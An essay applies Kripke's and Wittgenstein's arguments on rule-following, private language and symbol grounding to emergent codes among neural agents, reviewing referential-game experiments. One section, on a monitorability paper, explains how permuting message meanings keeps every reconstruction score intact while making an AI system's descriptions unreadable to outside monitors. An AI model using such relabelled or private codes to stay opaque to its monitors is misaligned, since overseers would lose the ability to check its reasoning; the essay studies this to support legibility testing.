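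A neural network can have a quus-like rule in a quite literal way. Suppose a receiver gets a signal and one object, and has to accept or reject the object. In training, the objects are between 1 and 10 centimetres across. After symbol 3, the program rewards the receiver for accepting red objects and rejecting all others. Let $r$ be 1 for a red object and 0 for any other, and let $d$ be the object's width in centimetres. Two trained receivers accept an object after symbol 3 under these conditions:

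$$\text{Receiver A: } r>\tfrac12\qquad\qquad \text{Receiver B: } r+\max(0,\,d-10)>\tfrac12$$

B's extra term is a common component of neural networks, a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold. Suppose B's random starting weights happened to include it. The unit outputs 0 for every training object, and a tiny change to it would not affect any answer, so gradient descent does not change it. The receivers can therefore go through the same rounds with the same answers and rewards.

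Then A and B both get symbol 3 with a blue ball 12 centimetres across. A computes 0 and rejects the ball, while B computes 2 and accepts it, as it would any object more than 10.5 centimetres across. The training record fits "red" and "red, or more than 10.5 centimetres across" equally well. An engineer would say that B has failed to generalise, which assumes that symbol 3 means "red".

Kripke had to imagine someone who knew every relevant fact about herself. Researchers can know almost that much about a network, since they can store every weight and every training round. They can predict what each receiver will do with any ball, but they can't tell from the predictions which receiver, if either, is making a mistake.

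### What the receivers are disposed to do

One answer is that a signal means whatever an agent is disposed to apply it to. Symbol 3 then means "red" for A and "red or over 10.5 centimetres" for B, so both are right about the ball.

Kripke's objection that dispositions run out has little force here. Simon Blackburn defended human dispositions by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian replied that it would be the same glass there, whereas a person who could add absurdly large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. The receivers don't need anything of the kind, because their formulas give an answer for every width. (The computer that runs them could still break down. In §193 Wittgenstein notes that people who think of a machine's movements as fixed in advance forget that its parts can bend or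 melt.)

The objection about mistakes is harder to answer. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We would naturally say that he adds badly, but on this account he correctly computes a different function. In the same way, a receiver that wins 97 per cent of its rounds would be following a rule with odd exceptions, and its losses wouldn't count as failures of understanding. Jared Warren has proposed counting only what people stably do in normal conditions, such as when they aren't drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone could specify such conditions without assuming what the person means. The proposal looks even less promising for networks, because a trained network usually produces its wrong answers with the same weights, and in the same working order, as its right ones.

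### What other agents do

Kripke's own solution relies on agreement with a community rather than on a fact about the individual. On his account, people may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his wrong answers aren't often bizarre. If nine receivers in a population of ten are like A and B is the tenth, B can be said to misapply symbol 3 because it disagrees with the others.

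But if nine of the ten receivers are like B, A is the odd one out, and if all ten are like B, no receiver is wrong. The sceptic can also raise his question again about the whole population, because its past use is as finite as an individual's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conclusion covers social facts as well as behavioural and mental ones.

Artificial agents raise a further problem, because they can agree so easily that their agreement is little evidence of correct use. Ten copies of B would all accept the blue ball. In *Lexical Consensus*, agents agreed on most pictures before they had any feedback from one another, largely because they shared a vision network. Polling copies of one network is much like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true, which Wittgenstein mocks in §265.

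### What the training rewarded

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have tried to derive standards from history. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A heart that can't pump is therefore defective, even if it has never pumped. The functional content that Shea and colleagues ascribe to signals is a related idea.

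On this view, the response to symbol 3 is judged by why training kept it, which is that the accepted objects were red. No object over 10 centimetres ever earned a reward, so B's extra term didn't help keep the response, and accepting the blue ball is a malfunction. This is an advantage over appealing to dispositions, because B can be wrong about something it always does.

But other descriptions explain the rewards just as well. One is "red and at most 10 centimetres across", and on that description A will be wrong when it accepts a large red ball. Preferring "red" requires a reason to count it as the better explanation. David Lewis offered one in 1983, when he held that some properties are objectively more natural than others and that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition. Perhaps "red" is similarly more natural than "red and at most 10 centimetres across", though it is not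 obvious that redness would seem especially natural to anyone without human eyes. History gives fairly good grounds for judging B wrong, but it doesn't single out one meaning for symbol 3.

### Did Kripke misread the paradox?

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on the *Philosophical Investigations*, thought that the whole search rests on a misreading of §201. Kripke relies on its opening, where Wittgenstein states the paradox that no rule could determine an action, because any action can be made to accord with the rule. But in the next paragraph Wittgenstein says that this involves a misunderstanding. The paradox arises only if a rule always needs an interpretation before anyone can act on it. He concludes that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it.

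For Baker and Hacker, then, writing 1002 after 1000 is part of what "+2" requires, so no extra fact has to connect the two. Anyone who doesn't know that 1002 comes next hasn't understood the order. One can still ask whether a pupil is following "+2" or some other rule, but the answer lies in how he explains, checks and teaches what he is doing, and how he responds to correction.

The receivers do none of these things. In §198 Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that a person goes by a signpost because he has been trained to react to it in a certain way. He objects that this gives only the cause of the reaction, and that people go by signposts only where there is a regular use of them, a custom. If he is right, it's premature to ask whether A or B is mistaken, because neither yet treats any use of symbol 3 as correct or incorrect.

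A critic can reply that this only moves the question to what makes a custom the custom of using 3 for red. John McDowell thinks the demand for an answer in more basic terms is confused. He may be right about people, who already have a language. But experimenters can't dismiss that demand, because they start with agents that have no customs and want to know what would have to be added.

### The diary and the beetle

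Wittgenstein concludes in §202 that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, so nobody can obey a rule "privately". From §243 he applies this to a language that only its speaker could understand, because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* points out that a diary in a secret code doesn't qualify, because someone else could in principle decipher it.

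In §258 Wittgenstein imagines writing "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in other words, since other people might understand them, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign. This is supposed to give "S" a meaning he can use later, but it leaves open what he means when he writes "S" again the following week.

If he means "the kind of sensation I'm having now", the entry can't be false, because the sensation he is describing also supplies the meaning of the description. If he means "the sensation I called 'S' before", there must already have been a settled way of using "S" for him to remember, which is what the private ceremony was supposed to create. Either way, whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein says this only means that one can't talk about "right" here.

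The difficulty is that the diarist has not yet established anything to remember, correctly or incorrectly. Readers have often taken it to be a worry about bad memory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on private language finds no support for that reading in Wittgenstein's text.

In §270 the diarist finds that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The sign now has a use, because he can report a rise in blood pressure without an instrument. Others can check his reports and learn the sign too, and it no longer matters whether the sensation is "really" the same each time.

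Wittgenstein uses the beetle example in §293 to make a similar point about a group. Everyone has a box, calls what is in it a "beetle", and can look only into their own. The boxes could contain different things or nothing, so if the word has a use among these people, it isn't as the name of the thing in the box. Wittgenstein is rejecting the idea that "pain" gets its meaning by naming a hidden object, not denying that people have pains.

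### An unshared code is not a private language

Wu and Xiao's experiment seems at first to be a case for this argument. Each of its two agents has a number, 0, 1 or 2, which its partner never sees. The agent itself sees the number only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent must choose one action that depends on its own number and another that depends on its partner's. It can also send one of six symbols or stay silent. Without messages, the agents choose the right action for the partner's number 33 per cent of the time, which is chance. With messages, they do so 91 per cent of the time. Each pair invents its own code, which other pairs usually can't use.

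These numbers are hidden from the partner, but the researchers can record every number and symbol, and anyone with the records could learn the code. Others could also learn the symbols an agent uses in notes to itself, even if no other agent ever receives them, just as they could learn to read a diary in cipher. Wittgenstein's argument excludes languages that others couldn't understand whatever they learned, so it gives no reason to deny meaning to a code just because only two agents share it.

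Some philosophers, such as Norman Malcolm, draw a stronger conclusion from Wittgenstein, that a language must actually be social. Baker and Hacker disagree, arguing that a human being isolated from birth could follow rules, provided that others could in principle learn them. Even the stronger view wouldn't obviously rule out a language between two agents, unless two are too few to make a community.

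A code can escape the private language argument and still have no standards of correct use. Anyone can learn to read a tree's age from its rings, for example, but the tree doesn't use its rings correctly or incorrectly.

### Does reward set a standard?

Wu and Xiao believe that their agents have a standard of correct use. They grant that the symbols are about hidden numbers, but argue that the receiver's success is a public check on how the symbols are used, and that the reward supplies the practice in which correct and incorrect uses can be told apart. They also argue that the agents start without words or customs, so the regularities Wittgenstein describes can arise without a prior rule. They say that whether the agents follow a rule or merely act in accord with one depends on philosophical commitments, and that "the structural facts are the same either way".

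The claim about regularity is well supported. The agents settled on stable codes even though nobody told them which symbol to use for which number. But regularity isn't enough for a rule. In §200 Wittgenstein imagines two people whose yells and stamps happen to translate into the moves of a chess game, and asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing.

The claim about reward is weaker. The reward depends on a formula that adds the relevant number, the agent's context (another number that only it sees) and the step, then divides the total by 3 and takes the remainder as the right action. No symbol appears in this formula, so it determines only which actions are right. A symbol is right only in the sense that the partner is used to it. Both agents also get the same reward, apart from a small penalty for speaking, so when a round goes badly, the reward doesn't show whether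 the sender used the wrong symbol or the receiver misread the right one.

The designers also supplied the formula. Wu and Xiao trained the agents on contexts 0 to 5 and tested them on 6, 7 and 8. The messages still carried the senders' numbers, but the agents' actions were right only about as often as they would be by chance. The formula gives a correct answer for context 7, so the agents were wrong by that standard, but nothing in their own activity had extended the standard to that case.

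The fact that someone else set the standard isn't enough reason to dismiss it. Teachers set standards for pupils, and the pupil of §185 doesn't get to decide what "+2" requires. But a pupil can later catch his own mistakes, object to other people's and appeal to the rule when they object to his. Wu and Xiao's agents don't help maintain a standard in these ways. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as acting in a way that seems both guided and normatively constrained by something general. Reward during training shapes what agents do, but they can't consult it or hold a partner to it.

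### Catching a slip

Another part of the same experiment comes closer. Wu and Xiao gave each agent an echo of its own last symbol, but replaced the echo with a random symbol in a quarter of cases. They also added a small penalty for speaking. When they forced the echo to differ from the symbol the agent had intended to send, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, and its new message was useful to the partner. Agents that received an "echo" from a different episode, with the same statistics, showed no such response, so the effect wasn't a reaction to just any extra input.

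In a variant where an agent's number could change partway through, the agent almost always answered a mismatch with the symbol for its new number instead of repeating itself. This result covers only the runs where the researchers could tell the possibilities apart.

This is a real check, and no designer specified which symbol the agent should compare with the echo. But it only catches errors like slips of the tongue, where the symbol that comes back differs from the one the agent chose. If the agent's weights drifted so that it began to choose symbol 4 where it used to choose symbol 3, it would send 4, get 4 back and detect no error. Whichever symbol the sender currently uses for a number still counts as right for the sender, as in the diarist's case. Unlike the diarist, the sender has a partner who could object.

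### How agents could correct each other

Existing experiments include something close to correction, but not quite correction itself. In Steels's games, the sender points to the right object after a failure, but it is scripted to do so. According to Wu and Xiao, Mitja Nikolaus gave receivers a way to signal that they hadn't understood, which made the agents generalise better but made their codes less compositional. Asking the sender to try again is still different from objecting that it used the wrong word.

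A better test would start with a population that has settled on a code and add a newcomer that swaps the meanings of two symbols. Every agent would also have an extra signal with no preset meaning. Using it would incur a small penalty and never directly earn a reward. The researchers would then see whether established agents came to use this signal when the newcomer misused a symbol.

The most informative rounds would be those in which the misuse did no harm, for instance because only one object was left to choose, since an objection there couldn't be a reaction to a lost reward. The researchers could also check whether agents objected when they only observed a misuse between two others, and whether the newcomer then changed its use for objects on which nobody had corrected it. As a control, they could deliver the same number of objections at unrelated moments, as Wu and Xiao did with their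 echoes. They could also swap two symbols in an established agent to see whether agents that correct others also accept correction.

Agents would presumably learn to do all this only if it made later rounds go better. That wouldn't discredit the result, since people benefit from correcting children too. Kripke's sceptic could still ask what makes an objection to the blue ball correct. Hannah Ginsborg holds that to mean something by a word, a speaker must be disposed to use it in certain ways and must also take those uses to be appropriate, though the speaker needn't have a rule in mind. An agent that objected to others and gave way to their objections would behave as if it met this condition, but it isn't clear what further behaviour would show that it did.

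## Whether a code extends beyond its inventors

Agents can correct each other's use of a symbol only if they already share a code, and a high success rate doesn't show that they do. A code can extend beyond the agents that first settled on it in several ways, each of which needs its own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the code work between training partners? | Success rate of agents that learned together |
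| Does a population agree on it? | Conventionality, or how often its members would choose the same symbol |
| Does it work with a stranger? | Success rate of a sender and a receiver that never trained together |
| Can an outside observer read it? | Whether a person or program that took no part in the game can work out what the messages convey |

New partners also differ in how unfamiliar they are. *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication* (2023) tests agents with new partners from the same population, who may have learned much the same code from partners they have in common. Agents from separately trained populations have no shared partners to learn from.

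If symbols are arbitrary, agents from separate populations should communicate no better than chance. Suppose each population develops a code with one symbol for each of $n$ objects, and all $n!$ codes are equally likely. Each object then has a $1/n$ chance of getting the same symbol in both populations, so a sender from one and a receiver from the other will succeed in $1/n$ of their rounds on average, the same rate as guessing.

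### Agents that both send and receive

Toquebiau and colleagues wanted a whole population to share one code. In their in-context reference game, both agents see the whole scene, and any two members of the population can play together. Agents switch between speaking and listening from round to round and use the same networks for both. So when an agent learns from a partner that 17 means the red square, it also becomes more likely to send 17 for that square.

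They also gave the agents an imitation objective. Once the target is revealed, the receiver adjusts its own sending rule to make the symbol it just received more likely for that target in that scene.

To measure agreement, they ask every agent which symbol it would send for a given target. If $u_w$ of the $N$ agents would send symbol $w$, conventionality for that target is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_w u_w(u_w-1)$$

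For example, if nine out of ten agents would send the same symbol, conventionality is $9\times 8/90$, or 80 per cent. The table shows the results for populations of ten after two million rounds, with ten photographs of faces in each scene.

| Roles | Imitation | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent sends and receives | Yes | 97.4 | 82.7 |
| Every agent sends and receives | No | 98.6 | 68.4 |
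| Five agents send, five receive | No | 88.5 | 13.8 |
| Five agents send, five receive | Yes | 86.1 | 18.9 |

Most of the agreement comes from having every agent play both roles. Imitation increases agreement further but slightly lowers success. Stronger imitation raises conventionality to 87 per cent, while success falls to 89 per cent. Imitation does little when the roles are split, because the agents that imitate never send.

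### Winning without a common language

A receiver can learn that one sender's symbol 3 and another's symbol 17 both go with the red square. It doesn't need to know which sender it is playing with, as long as nobody uses either symbol for anything else. Every round then ends in a win, so neither sender would gain by changing. If the second sender used 3 for the blue circle, receivers would sometimes choose the wrong object, and the senders would have a reason to change. The rewards therefore push senders to avoid clashes, which is much easier than agreeing on a shared code if there are plenty of spare symbols.

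The number of available symbols made a large difference in split populations. When Toquebiau and colleagues gave these populations only 10 symbols, conventionality was 80.5 per cent, although 10 were too few to play the game well. With 500 symbols, it was 6.1 per cent. Extra symbols made little difference in populations where every agent played both roles. Given between 35 and 500 symbols, these populations regularly used only 31 to 35, and conventionality stayed above 81 per cent.

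Receivers learn more slowly when they have to learn several codes at once. Split populations needed about 20 million rounds to reach 95 per cent success on faces, while the others needed about 500,000. Even at equal success, conventionality was 16 per cent in the split population and 74 per cent in the other, so unfinished training doesn't fully explain the lack of agreement.

A shared code is also easier for newcomers to learn. The researchers trained populations of 100 agents on scenes of three colours, with different amounts of imitation, and then added one new agent to each. The newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach 95 per cent success in populations trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with the most imitation, which were also the most conventional. This is partly because more conventional populations use fewer symbols. The newcomers only received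 messages, so the experiment shows that they could understand the code but not that they would use it as the others did.

The agents' agreement doesn't make their symbols equivalent to human words. Like the symbol for smiling, young, blond faces, others covered bundles of attributes, such as one for grey-haired men who weren't young and another for younger men with light facial hair. The researchers found these bundles by comparing targets and distractors using human attribute labels that the agents never saw. The symbols may also reflect things nobody labelled, such as lighting or the angle of the head.

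### Larger populations

In human experiments, larger groups tend to develop more systematic languages, so researchers expected the same of larger populations of agents. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained up to 50 senders and 50 receivers to pick out one photograph among 1,024. On new faces, single pairs won 89.0 per cent of rounds on average, populations of 10 pairs won 91.1 per cent, and populations of 50 pairs won 90.7 per cent. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, success fell slightly as populations grew. Training ten separate pairs takes about as much computation as training a population of ten pairs, so Chaabouni and colleagues also compared the populations with the best of ten single pairs. That pair did better than the ordinary population of 50 pairs on both faces and ImageNet.

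Having senders occasionally copy the most successful sender in a small group helped. With this imitation, populations of 50 pairs won 92.8 per cent of rounds on faces.

In the same experiments, success on one set of images was a poor guide to success on another. Single pairs trained on ImageNet won 96 per cent of rounds on ImageNet but only 37 per cent on faces. Two of these pairs differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point on ImageNet, yet one won 28 per cent of rounds on faces and the other 68 per cent, so they had evidently settled on quite different codes.

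Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, suspected that simulated populations were too uniform. In their reconstruction game, increasing the population from 2 senders and 2 receivers to 20 of each did not improve the code when all agents learned at the same speed. When the agents learned at different speeds, larger populations did better. The senders' messages became almost identical, and topographic similarity rose by 22 per cent. The researchers suggest that slow receivers force the senders to adopt a code that is easier to learn. But the large populations never surpassed the best population of 2 senders and 2 receivers, in which the senders learned faster than the receivers.

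These senders came to agree without ever receiving a message, so separating the roles of sender and receiver doesn't always prevent a common code. If receivers change slowly, two senders face much the same audience and have reason to settle on the same messages.

Toquebiau and colleagues tried much larger populations in scenes with one target and one distractor, giving each agent an average of 100,000 rounds.

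| Agents | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0 | 91.2 |
| 100 | 97.4 | 91.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.9 | 92.0 |

It is impressive that agreement survived in the population of 1,000, because any two agents met only about 100 times, compared with about 11,000 times in the population of ten. But agreement barely increased with population size. Together, the three studies suggest that how agents learn from one another matters more than how many there are, at least when they communicate with arbitrary symbols.

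### Sketches that strangers understand

Population size matters much more when agents can draw. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), the sender's message is a sketch made of straight strokes, and the receiver chooses among ten images. The two agents see different images of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten 7s, so the sender can't just trace what the receiver will see. For each population size, Kim trained 16 populations separately and then paired senders from one with receivers from another.

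| Images | Agents per population | Success with strangers (%) | Success within the population (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 22.9 | 95 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 89.8 | 95 |
| Small photographs | 1 | 15.7 | 60 |
| Small photographs | 64 | 46.0 | 60 |

An agent that guessed would be right in 10 per cent of rounds. Success within the population is the same at every size because training stopped once it reached that level. For digits, the median success rate among pairs of large populations was 97 per cent, well above the mean, so most pairs communicated almost perfectly and a minority did much worse.

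Resemblance explains why strangers can manage this. A symbolic code works equally well if the symbols 3 and 17 are swapped throughout, but swapping the sketches for the digits 1 and 8 would make both harder to recognise for any receiver that has learned to look at digits. Two populations that have never met therefore have a reason to draw a 1 in similar ways. Kim tested this with reference sketches optimised only for resemblance to the image. The agents' sketches came closer to these as populations grew, and agents whose sketches were closer were better understood by strangers, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 in magnitude.

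A lone agent, which sends only to itself, can succeed with idiosyncratic drawings, but an agent with 256 partners has to draw something that all of them can interpret. Success with strangers grew far more slowly when only one side varied, with many senders sharing a single receiver or many receivers sharing a single sender.

As populations grew, their members' sketches of the same image became less alike, while the sketches of different populations became more alike. Agreement within a population therefore doesn't explain why others could understand its sketches. Each agent also had separate networks for drawing and interpreting, so unlike the agents of Toquebiau and colleagues, it couldn't use what it learned in one role in the other.

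The strangers in this experiment all had the same network design and learned from the same images, so some of their mutual understanding may come from processing images in similar ways. People differ more from these agents than the agents do from each other, and the sketches still look highly abstract to people, even in the largest populations. A code can therefore work well among strangers even when an outside observer can't read it.

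### The relabelling argument

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that some measures of success can't establish legibility at all. The argument starts from a sender and receiver that play a reconstruction game. Permute the sender's messages, and let the receiver undo the permutation before it interprets them. If $\sigma$ is the sender's rule, $\rho$ the receiver's and $r$ the relabelling, then

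$$(\rho\circ r^{-1})\circ(r\circ\sigma)=\rho\circ\sigma$$

where $\circ$ means that the rule on the right applies first. The relabelling cancels out, so the receiver reconstructs exactly what it did before, and every score based on the reconstruction stays the same.

In a code of three English words, the sender might at first use "red", "blue" and "green" for objects of those colours. The sender might then switch to calling red objects "blue", blue objects "green" and green objects "red".

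| Object | New message | Receiver's answer | English reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "blue" | Red | Blue |
| Blue | "green" | Blue | Green |
| Green | "red" | Green | Red |

The receiver interprets every message correctly, but someone who reads the words as ordinary English gets every one wrong. Anyone who knew how the meanings had been permuted could read the code perfectly, so it isn't a private language in Wittgenstein's sense. But the English reader couldn't tell from a reconstruction score, however high, that the words had changed their meanings. The same is true of success in a referential game, and of conventionality if the whole population adopts the same permutation. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether outsiders can read a code.

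The argument shows only what could happen. As Denamganaï notes, good reconstruction and legibility may still go together in the systems that training produces. A complete permutation is also unlikely if agents start from ordinary English, but if they have not been taught English, nothing initially favours the code an English reader would use.

Denamganaï tested the legibility of English descriptions that one network writes of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, so that a partner network can reconstruct them. A language model that read these descriptions could usually tell which conversation they came from. It was much worse at telling a true account of the conversation from versions with one or two claims altered. For two monitored models, the descriptions closed only about 12 and 25 per cent of the gap between the reader's baseline and a perfect ranking, while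 the conversation itself closed more than 90 per cent. Private conventions made one of the two systems somewhat harder for an outside network to read, but they weren't the main cause, since both systems had the same trouble with altered claims.

### Translating an emergent code

If agents start without English, an observer has to work out the code from scratch. Researchers had earlier trained translators on messages paired with human descriptions of the same images. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used no such pairs. They trained agents to pick out photographs using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. Then they gave the translator the messages and a separate set of English captions, with nothing to indicate which message went with which caption.

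The translator starts as a language model trained on English, and further training on the agents' messages gives it a shared internal representation for both languages. It then learns by translating a text into the other language and back, trying to recover the original. It is also trained to restore texts that the researchers have garbled.

The researchers scored each translation by its overlap with the closest of five human captions, using BLEU, a measure that runs from 0 to 100. The average was between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on which distractors the agents had trained with. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, but it had fewer of those to learn from, so the lower score doesn't show that the agents' code is easier to translate than Chinese.

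A separate measure compares the translation with the photograph itself. Translations of the trained agents' messages scored 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the meaningless messages of untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions. This puts them roughly a fifth to a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human one. The translations often got the main subject right but added something that wasn't in the photograph, such as a computer mouse.

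The translator's difficulty is closely related to the relabelling argument. If red, blue and green objects were equally common and appeared in the same surroundings, nothing in two unpaired sets of text would show which symbol corresponded to "red". But in real photographs, zebras and surfboards appear with different frequencies and alongside different things, which gives the translator patterns to match.

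Some of the score may also come from the translator producing typical captions. A translator that always produced "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" would sometimes be right. Untrained agents are a weak control for this, because their messages look nothing like those of trained agents. A better control would score each translation against a randomly chosen photograph. If the score hardly fell, the translator would be using little information from the messages.

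Even a very good translation would show only that the messages carry enough information for an outsider to recover what a caption mentions. The agents might be using a texture that happens to occur with zebras, and the translator would still be right to write "zebra". Both agents also shared a vision network pretrained on ImageNet, so they didn't have to discover such distinctions themselves.

It also would not show that the agents had converged on anything universal. The code from each training run needed its own translator, and when one translator handled a photograph well, another was no more likely to do so.

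Levy and colleagues propose a stricter test for future work, which is to translate a message into English and back into symbols, then see whether the receiver still chooses the right photograph. An even stricter test would start with English captions written by people who had never seen the agents' messages. If the receiver still chose correctly, English speakers would be able to both read the code and use it.

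## Grounding: whether the signals are about the world

Signals need a connection to the world, usually called grounding, to be about anything without a human interpreter. Translating the agents' messages into English doesn't provide this connection, because it only links the messages to other symbols. The translation helps researchers, who already know what English words stand for.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

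In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up an unknown word would only lead to more unknown words. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts, because they know a good deal about the world the texts describe. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have nothing to start from.

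Harnad thought that a computer program manipulating symbols by their shapes is like the learner without a first language. Its symbols may mean something to the people who use it, as the words in a book do to readers, but they mean nothing to the program. He built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980. Searle imagined following rules for answering Chinese messages so well that nobody would notice he didn't know the language.

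*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) shows formally that nobody can learn a whole dictionary from its definitions alone, because the definitions are circular. Suppose a dictionary defines "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big" and "giant" as "big person". A reader who knows only "not" and "person" can't work out any of the three. If someone teaches her "big" by showing her big things, she can work out the other two herself. So not every word needs its own connection to the world. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, estimates that people must learn around 1,000 words directly and can then learn the rest from definitions.

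In Harnad's proposed solution, an agent first learns to detect the perceptual features that distinguish, for example, horses from other things, and then attaches a name to whatever has those features. Finally, it combines names into descriptions, so an agent that can recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" without seeing one. Harnad thought the names were "just an inert taxonomy", without meaning, until the agent could combine them into statements. By this standard, most one-symbol codes in referential games have no meaning yet, however reliably the symbols go with objects. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi also argues that going from signs tied to things to symbols related to each other is the part of the problem that most needs research.

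### Steels's claim to have solved it

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, calls a symbol grounded if its user has an effective method, such as a classifier, for deciding which objects it applies to. Robots had such methods by the early 1970s. Shakey, for example, could obey a command to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid. But its programmers had decided what counted as big and as a pyramid, so the meanings came from them. Steels thinks the same of supervised learning, because people choose the examples and take the categories from an existing language. He therefore asks whether machines can produce meanings of their own, and argues that his robots do:

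1. The robots have bodies and sensors, and nobody controls them once the experiment starts.
2. Their task makes some distinctions matter, and they introduce new distinctions when they need them.
3. They develop their own classifiers from what their cameras deliver.
4. They invent words for their categories, and feedback from the games brings words and categories into line across the population.
5. They succeed in almost every game, which they couldn't do by chance, and no human supplied the words or their meanings.
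6. So they have created and grounded their own symbols.

His main example is a game in which humanoid robots walk up to a table and name colour samples. His colour simulations with Belpaeme support the fourth premise well.

The fifth premise is weaker. Steels calls success in the games the objective test of his claim, but neural agents can also succeed with pictures of random noise. Their symbols may well be grounded by his definition, because each agent has a method for deciding when to use them, but they aren't grounded in things like dogs or telephones. This doubt applies less to Steels's robots, because he could inspect the colour prototypes behind their words.

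### What the designers put in

Three years before Steels made his claim, Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* set a condition for any solution. An agent may have sensors, computing power and ways of learning, but it may not start with any meanings, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them later. Taddeo and Floridi call this the zero semantical commitment condition. They examined eight proposals, including Harnad's, and found that none met it.

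Taddeo and Floridi objected that Paul Vogt's robot guessing game, a close relative of Steels's games, shows how robots come to share symbols they have already grounded, not how they ground them. Similarly, people who know no Chinese can't learn what its words mean by sharing a dictionary written only in Chinese. Steels has a partial answer, since success in his games also shapes the categories. But another of their objections applies to his games too. They wrote that the programmer of a system that learned from rewards had set its tasks, its goals and what counted as success, and had thereby imported meaning from outside.

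Designers of language games can supply meanings in at least three ways. They can give the agents a vision network trained on pictures that people labelled, describe objects as lists of attributes, or choose the reward.

| Experiment | Vision trained on human labels | Attributes listed by hand | Reward or goal set by designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues, photographs | Yes | No | Yes |
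| Kottur and colleagues, objects with colour, shape and style | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steels and Belpaeme, colours | No | Partly (a colour space based on human vision) | Yes |
| Dessì and colleagues, photographs as raw pixels | No | No | Yes |

A network that has learned to recognise dogs from labelled photographs already separates dogs from telephones. If agents that use it develop a symbol for dogs, they have attached a signal to a category that people supplied. This can matter a good deal, because the biases that Ohmer and colleagues gave their vision networks carried over into the agents' messages. Agents that receive a list of attributes instead of images have even less to discover.

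The designers chose the goal in every experiment in the table. The model by Grouchy and colleagues comes closest to avoiding this, because it had no explicit reward, but its designers still decided that robots would produce offspring when they met. Taddeo and Floridi raise a similar objection to artificial evolution in general, where the programmer takes the place of natural selection.

Perhaps no agent could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. Müller (2015) argues this against their own solution in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* describes a robot whose first meanings are the internal states that accompany its actions, such as turning left, whatever the purpose of the action. Taddeo and Floridi contrast this with Wittgenstein's language games, which they think clearly break the condition because they depend on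 goals and on agreement among speakers. Müller replies that a robot without goals can't succeed or fail at anything, so it can't use a symbol rightly or wrongly, any more than a sunflower can when it turns towards the sun. He adds that any goals the robot does have are built in or come from outside, which the condition rules out.

Müller seems right that the condition is too strict. Animals get their basic goals from evolution, and nobody concludes from this that their alarm calls are about nothing. But he isn't defending Steels. He thinks Steels's robots model communication without actually communicating, much as a model of lactation produces no milk, and that the programmers define what counts as success.

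The difference between giving an agent a goal and giving it a meaning is a matter of degree. A designer who rewards agents for eating only ripe fruit hasn't told them which colours to group together, but she has made it very likely that they will have a signal for the colours of ripe fruit. It is therefore useful to ask how far a particular meaning depends on a particular design choice. Designers could test this by changing the reward, the attributes or the vision network and seeing whether the symbols change too.

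### Five kinds of grounding

People who disagree about grounding often mean different things by the word. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to referential games.

| Kind | What it connects | What a referential game can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A signal and the thing it is about | Possible, under two conditions |
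| Sensorimotor | A signal and the agent's sensory or motor states | Yes with pictures or sensors, no with lists of attributes |
| Relational | A signal and other signals | Very little, since agents never explain one signal by others |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understandings of what they say | Partly: training aligns the agents, but they usually can't ask what a signal meant |
| Epistemic | A signal and a store of facts | None |

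Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other kinds, even sensorimotor grounding, connect them only to other representations. They imagine a network that learns from recordings of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. Its words would have rich links to sights and movements, but it would have learned only to predict more of the recordings.

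Referential grounding has two conditions. First, a state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution or learning must have kept that state because it carried the information. As in Millikan's account of function, this history makes mistakes possible.

Agents in a referential game can meet both conditions fairly easily. Symbol 3 carries information about the target, and training keeps it because the receiver uses that information to win. What the symbol is about then depends on what winning depended on. (History may still leave several candidates, as with the two receivers that agreed about every object in training.)

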